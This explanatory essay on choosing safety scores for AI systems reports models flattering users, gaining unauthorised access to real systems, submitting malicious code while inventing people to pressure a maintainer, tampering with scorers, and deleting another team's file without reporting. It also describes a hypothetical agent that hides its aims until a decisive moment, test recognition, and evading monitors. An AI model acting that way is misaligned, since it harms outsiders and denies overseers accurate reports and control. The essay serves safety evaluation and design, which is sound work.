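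Training can improve a model's judgement about when to ask for information. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) rewarded a model for asking only when it lacked necessary information. After 120 training tasks, the model asked better questions on new tasks and solved more of them. Training on database queries also improved its questions in software engineering, and vice versa, which suggests that the model learned something general about noticing what it didn't know.

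### Irreversible does not mean bad

Since catastrophes are irreversible, one shortcut is to have the system avoid, or ask about, everything it can't undo. *POLAR* (2026) gives the definition from classical planning, in which an action is reversible if some sequence of later actions restores the initial state. *Learning to Undo* (2025) penalizes irreversibility by subtracting λ(1 − Φ) from the reward of every action, where Φ estimates how reversible the action is and λ sets the size of the penalty.

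This penalises good actions as well as bad ones. Suppose a delivery earns 1 and λ is 2. The robot can't get the parcel back afterwards, so Φ is 0 and each delivery scores −1. The robot therefore keeps its parcels. In the Heaven or Hell problem, the gate to the city is just as irreversible as the gate to the yard, so a robot that refuses every irreversible action stays in the depot. Under Kosoy's more precise definition of a trap, an action is safe if it doesn't reduce the value the learner can still obtain in the long run, whether or not the learner can go back. Applying this definition requires knowing what is valuable, which seemed unnecessary when testing only for reversibility.

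Pessimistic learners have a milder form of the problem. Cohen and Hutter's learner avoids being the first to cause any event within the theorem's scope, even a successful delivery to a new district. The mentor can cause such an event first, though, and the learner may then repeat it.

A reversible action can also be harmful. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort the actions of software agents into five classes, from those that only read data to those that nobody can undo, such as sending information to outsiders. They stress that the classes don't measure severity, because an action can do serious harm before anyone reverses or compensates for it. They say exact restoration is possible only if there is a complete record of the earlier state, someone has the authority to restore it, and nobody outside has seen or acted on the change. Undoing an action can also do damage, as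 when restoring a saved copy of a file in their experiments erased work that someone else had added since.

Their default rule requires approval for any action that can't be undone exactly. A version that also tracked what data the agent had read would have required approval 1,904 times across 1,209 recorded harmless runs by an older model, or about 1.6 times per run. It would have stopped all 29 attacks that they could trace to a particular action, compared with 18 for a rule requiring approval before any change to data. However, the classes are open to dispute. When Sufi reviewed a sample of tools with an AI's help, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft list.

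Reversibility seems more useful for deciding when to demand evidence than what to forbid. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) studied coding agents that damaged correct work after a user falsely accused them of a mistake. Holding back destructive actions until the agent cited evidence or the user confirmed a second time cut this damage by about 72 per cent. The agents still often admitted to mistakes they hadn't made, but these false admissions led them to destroy work less often.

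Making an action reversible helps only if somebody learns of the mistake in time. When Zhao and colleagues gave 13 earlier agents a tool for restoring cancelled records, the agents that had held back became more willing to act. Twelve of the 13 acted on one record after a search had returned two, and eleven of those twelve told the user about the second record in at most half of the runs in which they acted.

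## Which kind of AI risk calls for which score

Designers who have to choose among these scores can start with four questions about the risk itself.

- Can the harm be undone? If so, a total or an average is a fair measure, because later good work can make up for earlier mistakes. If not, the chance of never causing the harm matters more.
- Do failures occur independently or together? A thousand unrelated mistakes spread over a year and a thousand in the same hour give the same yearly average, but the second is much harder to cope with.
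- Who chooses the situations? A test predicts behaviour in use only if the same source supplies the situations in both. That source may be chance, a user looking for a weakness, or the system itself.
- Does anyone observe the harm? If nobody does, every score omits it.

The table gives typical answers for six risks.

| Risk | Can the harm be undone? | Do failures occur together? | Who chooses the situations? | Does anyone observe the harm? | Most useful score |
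|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents while exploring | Sometimes | Rarely | Chance and the learner | Usually | Strong violation from the first episode, or the chance of no accident if harm is irreversible |
| A slightly wrong objective | Usually, if people notice early | Yes | Ordinary users | Often not | Regret measured by a separate objective |
| A change in the situations met | Sometimes | Yes | The outside world | Often late | Regret or harm over a short window |
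| Users who search for failures | Sometimes | Yes, once a method spreads | An attacker | Sometimes | Chance of at least one success in many attempts |
| A system with aims of its own | Perhaps not | Yes | The system | Perhaps too late | Chance of never causing a catastrophe, if the system picks its moment |
| Many copies failing at once | Sometimes | Yes | Whatever triggers the shared fault | Usually | Tail of the total harm across all copies |

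### Accidents while exploring

Suppose a robot arm in a bottling plant learns a new grip by trial and error. One learning algorithm breaks 300 bottles in the first week and one a week after that. Another breaks ten every week. From week 34, the first algorithm has broken fewer bottles in total, so a plant that expects to use the arm for years should choose it. Regret gives the same answer if the reward includes the price of the broken bottles. The plant can replace the bottles, so it doesn't need a more cautious score.

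The arm might also crush the hand of someone standing nearby, and a low total by year three doesn't undo an injury in the first week. For this harm, the designers should require no violations from the first episode and apply the limit to actual harm, not expected harm. They can start from a strictly safe policy, or cap the arm's force whenever a person is within reach. The arm can still break bottles while it learns, so one machine may need a different score for each kind of harm.

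### A slightly wrong objective

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

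Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's stored tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because users had responded well. By Sunday 27 April, the model's sycophancy was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

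OpenAI trained GPT-4o between releases, partly on users' ratings, and the model did not learn during conversations. A product that updates its weights every few hours has a faster version of the same feedback loop.

More caution about the worst cases would not have helped, because CVaR of user ratings covers the answers users liked least, and users liked many of the harmful answers here. Regret measured by the training reward would also have looked low. OpenAI needed to measure regret by a separate objective, such as the opinion of reviewers who read the conversations but were not being flattered themselves, or the users' own opinion some weeks later. OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process.

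A small flaw can add up to a lot of harm at this scale. Longterm Wiki's copy of OpenAI's first statement puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million. Suppose all of them used the new version for four days, and it gave one extra piece of seriously bad advice per 10,000 users per week. That would be about 29,000 extra pieces of bad advice. A week's trial with 10,000 users would on average have produced one, and the user who got it might well have given it a thumbs-up.

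Low-stakes decisions can add up to a disaster in this way, as Christiano warned. OpenAI could reverse its update because people noticed the change within days and the old version still existed. Slower drift is harder to catch. Suppose each update makes a system's advice 0.1 per cent worse, and the developer's test can detect only differences above 1 per cent. Every update passes a comparison with the version before it, but after 1,000 updates the advice has only 37 per cent of its original quality. That would take about seven months at Composer's pace of one update every five hours. The developer can catch the drift by keeping an old version as the reference policy and comparing every new version with it.

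### A change in the situations met

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which a sudden change of situation turned a test into a real break-in. Evaluators had told Claude models that they were working in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration left the models online, and they gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. The task they had been assigned in the simulation, attacking a computer, had a victim on the real internet. The models were not learning, so these cases concern the change of situation alone.

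An average over a long period can hide such a change. Suppose a system fails in 0.1 per cent of its episodes. Then something in the world changes, and the system fails in half of the next 1,000 episodes before retraining fixes the problem. Over a million episodes, its failure rate is 0.15 per cent, which looks like a slight deterioration, but over the worst 1,000 it is 50 per cent. Designers should therefore compute regret or harm over a short window, about as long as they need to notice a problem and retrain.

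A short window shows how quickly the system recovers, which is enough if the harm is reversible. If the harm is irreversible, the designers also need to know how often the system stops or asks for help in new situations.

### Users who search for failures

For a month in spring 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the security company Gray Swan invited the public to compete for $171,800 in prizes by making AI agents misbehave. Participants made 1.8 million attempts to elicit 44 kinds of harmful behaviour from 22 models, and about 62,000 (3.4 per cent) succeeded (Gray Swan, 2025).

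An attacker who keeps trying can still defeat an agent that resists 96.6 per cent of attacks. If every attempt had the same independent 3.4 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 30 per cent over ten attempts and 97 per cent over a hundred. Towards AI reports a similar actual result, in which attacks succeeded against nearly all the agents within 10 to 100 attempts.

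When the risk is a determined attacker, the useful score is the chance of at least one success in as many attempts as the attacker would make. CVaR understates this risk because a dangerous prompt hardly changes it if ordinary users almost never type that prompt. But an attacker who finds the prompt can use it every time and then post it online for others.

Learning during use can help or hurt the defender. The developer can train the system on each successful attack, so the same prompt may fail a few hours later. But if the system learns from users' reactions, attackers can supply some of its training data. Their attempts then affect later versions too, and a count of successful attacks on the current version leaves out that damage.

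### A system that waits for a decisive moment

Some researchers worry that an AI system could acquire aims that its developers didn't intend, and hide them. For example, an agent might run a company's servers without fault for two years, then lock everyone out once the company also gives it control of the backups. Such an agent would have a reason to behave well while people could correct it, and to act on its own aims only when they no longer could.

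Suppose the company began with a 5 per cent suspicion that its agent was only waiting for its chance. After a million faultless tasks the suspicion should still be 5 per cent, because a trustworthy agent would have produced the same record. The record is excellent evidence against random faults, though, because an agent that failed at random once in 10,000 tasks would have only an e^(−100) chance of completing them all without a failure.

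The record becomes informative if some tasks look to the agent like the moment it is waiting for. Suppose the developers stage 100 false opportunities, and a disloyal agent would have a 2 per cent chance of falling for each one. It would have a 0.98^100, or 13 per cent, chance of passing all 100. A clean result would then reduce the probability that the agent is disloyal from 5 per cent to 0.7 per cent. But if the agent recognises every staged opportunity, that probability stays at 5 per cent, however many the developers stage.

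It is hard to tell how often models recognise a test. According to Forkast, the evaluator Apollo Research found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned the possibility of an alignment test in 16 per cent of samples, compared with 43 per cent for a version of GPT-5.5. Apollo cautioned that the newer model could be less aware of being tested, or its awareness could be less visible. Forkast concludes that the model hides its awareness, because it reasons more often about how it will be graded. That is some evidence of hiding, but a model can think about grades without concealing anything.

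When the risk is that a system will deliberately cause a catastrophe, the right score is the probability that it never does, assuming it would pick the worst moment to act. Its past conduct is weak evidence of that probability, so developers have to estimate it from what the system is able to do and what it can access. For example, denying it control of the backups limits the damage it can do, whatever its aims are. Regret isn't a useful score for this risk, because retraining would start only after the system had acted.

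### A safety case that tolerates errors

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues, in which debates train an AI research assistant, is an attempt to handle a possibly disloyal system in a setting where a few errors do little harm. It rests on four claims:

1. Training has taught the system to debate nearly as well as it can.
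2. A system that debates this well gives wrong answers in only a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate below some limit ε during use.
4. A system with this error rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

For the third claim, the debates continue after release. The system's answers and actions become debate questions, such as whether a step is the right one for the research, and the developer regularly retrains the system on the results. This is meant to catch a system that behaved well in training only to get through it. A specially trained copy also checks each finished research paper in several debates, and the developer uses the paper only if it passes all of them.

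The fourth claim depends on how many bad actions successful sabotage would take. Buhl and colleagues call this number Z but give no value for it. Suppose one run contains 10,000 actions and the error rate is 0.1 per cent, so a run has ten errors on average. If Z is 50 and the errors are independent, the chance of 50 or more errors in one run is less than one in a billion billion. If errors could add up across five runs, the chance would be about even. If Z is 1, sabotage is almost certain to be possible in any run.

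A disloyal system's errors would be correlated, which weakens the argument. If ε is an average over 100 runs, the system could behave perfectly in 99 and make all 1,000 permitted errors in the last. The limit must therefore hold within each run, which requires retraining to take effect quickly and the debates to identify bad actions. Buhl and colleagues also mention sabotage over long periods, through statements that are misleading but not false. Resetting the datacentre between runs makes this harder but doesn't rule it out.

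The argument would not apply where one bad action is enough to cause a disaster, as with an agent that controls a power station or the only copy of a hospital's records. In such cases the fourth claim is false by definition, and the third fails because retraining can't undo permanent damage. The sketch also excludes questions that involve value judgements and systems that are extremely superhuman. It doesn't cover a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users either, because nobody can reset the world between conversations.

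Among other ideas for high-stakes settings, Buhl and colleagues suggest holding the debates over several candidate actions before the system carries any of them out. This would reduce the number of errors that affect the world, but they say it would not be enough on its own.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues that alignment safety cases tend to justify a finished system at release, whereas engineers in safety-critical industries use a safety case to manage hazards throughout a system's life. The debate sketch is less open to this criticism than most, because training continues during use. But if a system keeps learning, the developer would also have to keep checking the safety case's claims, including the value of Z.

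### Many copies failing at once

Suppose two fleets each have 10,000 delivery robots running the same software, and each robot has a 1 in 10,000 chance of blocking a crossing on any given day. Faults in the first fleet are independent, while in the second a single shared fault stops every robot on the same day.

| | Independent faults | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average blocked crossings per day | 1 | 1 |
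| Days with no blocked crossing | 37% | 99.99% |
| CVaR at 0.1% for one robot's day | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| CVaR at 0.1% for the whole fleet's day | 5.7 | 1,000 |

Any score computed robot by robot is the same for both fleets, so only a score for the whole fleet can distinguish them. The difference matters because a city can cope with six blocked crossings far more easily than with 10,000. The fleet with the shared fault will also look better in most trials, because it has no failures on 9,999 days out of 10,000.

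Adding robots to a fleet does not add evidence about a fault they all share. Ten thousand robots log 3 million robot-days in 300 days, but that record covers only 300 days of weather, traffic and software updates. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that such a fault occurs less than once in 10,000 days takes 30,000 days without one, or about 82 years.

Shared faults are common in software. OpenAI's sycophantic update reached its users within two days, so their conversations all had the same flaw at once. Copies of a system can also affect each other. During a security test in July 2026, an agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing the accounts it had created. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, later agents found and used these. An evaluator would therefore have been wrong to count the runs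 as independent.

The remedy is to limit how many copies can fail together. If the company gives each update to only 100 robots for the first week, a fault that appears that week blocks at most 100 crossings a day. A fault triggered by the first snow of winter will still affect the whole fleet if the company released the update in June.

### A cheating rate and an incident report

Two publications from late 2026 show that a developer can learn different things from the frequency of events than from a single event. The models in both were not learning during the tests, so the results are evidence about fixed policies.

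Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios cover 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using, and finished without filing a report. Scores ranged from 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

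Every model faced the same scenarios, so the tracker is good for comparing them, and a gap that wide is unlikely to be chance. It is less informative about the size of the harm, because the run that deleted the file counts the same as a trick that hurt nobody would. A low rate can also mean many incidents, since 0.8 per cent of a million runs a day is 8,000 cases of cheating.

Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes the view that cheating on small tasks is a sign of worse behaviour when more is at stake. An Anthropic study from August, cited in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами* (2026), gives this some support. In that study, models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. The reverse inference, that a model which rarely cheats on small tasks is safe with large ones,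 is much weaker, because a model that waits for a decisive moment would also have a low cheating rate.

In the UK incident, UK AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times on seven models, with internet access on and the developers' safety filters off. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no resulting harm.

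This incident scores about zero on recorded harm. It is important because it showed that such behaviour was possible, and that one person's vigilance had prevented the damage. But it is a poor basis for estimating a rate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports the behaviour in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs, or 21 per cent. Even if the runs had been independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 35 per cent. In some runs, a faulty prompt had also led the agent to believe that the task had no legitimate solution. UK AISI says it can't tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

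An incident does give investigators something to examine in detail. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) introduces the results of a longer study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, by Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026). They restarted the attack from a summary of the model's earlier work, with simulated tools in place of the internet, and edited the summary to add up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person who had nothing to do with the test. With more evidence, Mythos 5 more often said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person, but it continued attacking in every sample. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

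They then built 100 simulated scenarios of the same kind to measure how often such an event occurs. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it did not, the main reason in its written reasoning.

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
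| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected the attack to be difficult. It might attack where attacking is easier, and the percentage alone doesn't show this.

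The zero for Opus 5.5 is also uncertain because the newer Anthropic models' outputs mentioned a possible alignment test much more often than those of Mythos 5, which did so in only 2 per cent of runs. The newer models may have behaved better because Anthropic had trained them better, or because they detected the test's purpose. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about the explanation. GPT-6 Astra's outputs described its tool results as made up in 89 per cent of runs, so its score of 32 per cent may not reflect what it would do on the real internet.

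### Harm that nobody records

All the scores count only harm that somebody has defined and detected. Suppose a system does 100 harmful things a month and its monitor catches 80 per cent of them, so the record shows 80. If the system learns to do half as much harm, the record falls to 40. The record also falls to 40 if the system does as much harm as before but learns to act in ways that the monitor catches only 40 per cent of the time. A learner trained to reduce recorded harm will tend towards whichever change is easier. This requires no intention to deceive, as with Composer's habit of putting off risky edits by asking clarifying questions.

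Even careful searches by experts can miss serious failures. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for unauthorised access during its cybersecurity tests and found three incidents. The search had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth, from seven months earlier. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, of which Claude reviewed 9.2 million, and found no further case as serious. UK AISI treats the rates of cheating detected in its own study as lower bounds because its monitor may miss cases. NIST, the US standards agency, similarly warns that its figures show what its review tool detected, not how a model behaves in absolute terms.

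Asking the system is not a reliable check. Models that had cheated called their behaviour wrong less than half the time when UK AISI questioned them, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Reading a model's reasoning can fail too. Mythos 5 often argued on bad grounds that its target was simulated, for example because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, though many human programmers keep such files. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that a monitor may accept such a justification and let the action through.

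Designers can estimate how many failures they are missing by planting known cases. If the monitor finds 80 of 100 planted failures, they can divide the recorded number of real failures by 0.8 to estimate the total. They can also have two reviewers search separately. If one finds 40 failures, the other finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 40 × 30/20 = 60. The reviewers have found 50 failures between them, so about ten remain undiscovered. Both estimates are too low if some failures are hard for everyone to find. Continued learning makes that more likely, because training removes the failures that the monitor catches and leaves the others.

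It helps to keep at least one measure of harm out of the training reward, so that designers can compare it with the measure the system is learning to reduce. If the measure used in training falls and the separate one doesn't, the system has probably learned to keep harm from being recorded.

### Several scores or one decisive limit

Reporting several scores together makes this kind of gaming easier to notice. A system that lowers its recorded harm by refusing to act also earns less reward, and one that avoids many small injuries but risks a rare disaster does worse on a score for the worst outcomes. Using several scores also protects against a wrong guess about which risk will occur. For example, OpenAI's release-blocking tests in April 2025 dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. GPT-4o passed them, but they did not measure sycophancy.

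The same episode also supports having one decisive limit. OpenAI had conflicting evidence, and it let good test results and satisfied users outweigh the unease of its expert testers. A developer with many scores and no rule for disagreements can always find some that favour release. A limit fixed in advance prevents this, because extra reward can't offset a breach. It also gives a regulator or an engineer on duty one clear condition for shutting the system down. Such a limit matters most when harm is irreversible, because a good average doesn't make up for that harm.

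OpenAI's response was closer to setting several limits. It promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence was indirect measures or testers' impressions and trials with users looked good. But adding checks also adds false alarms. If ten independent checks each have a 5 per cent chance of wrongly stopping a good update, together they stop about 40 per cent of good updates. For a product that updates every five hours, that means about two good updates blocked a day, and tired staff would soon start to override the checks.

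A workable compromise is to let only a few limits block an update automatically, and to reserve them for irreversible harm. The other scores can trigger an investigation while the previous version stays in service. That version must be safe to keep running, and it may not be if the world has changed since its release.
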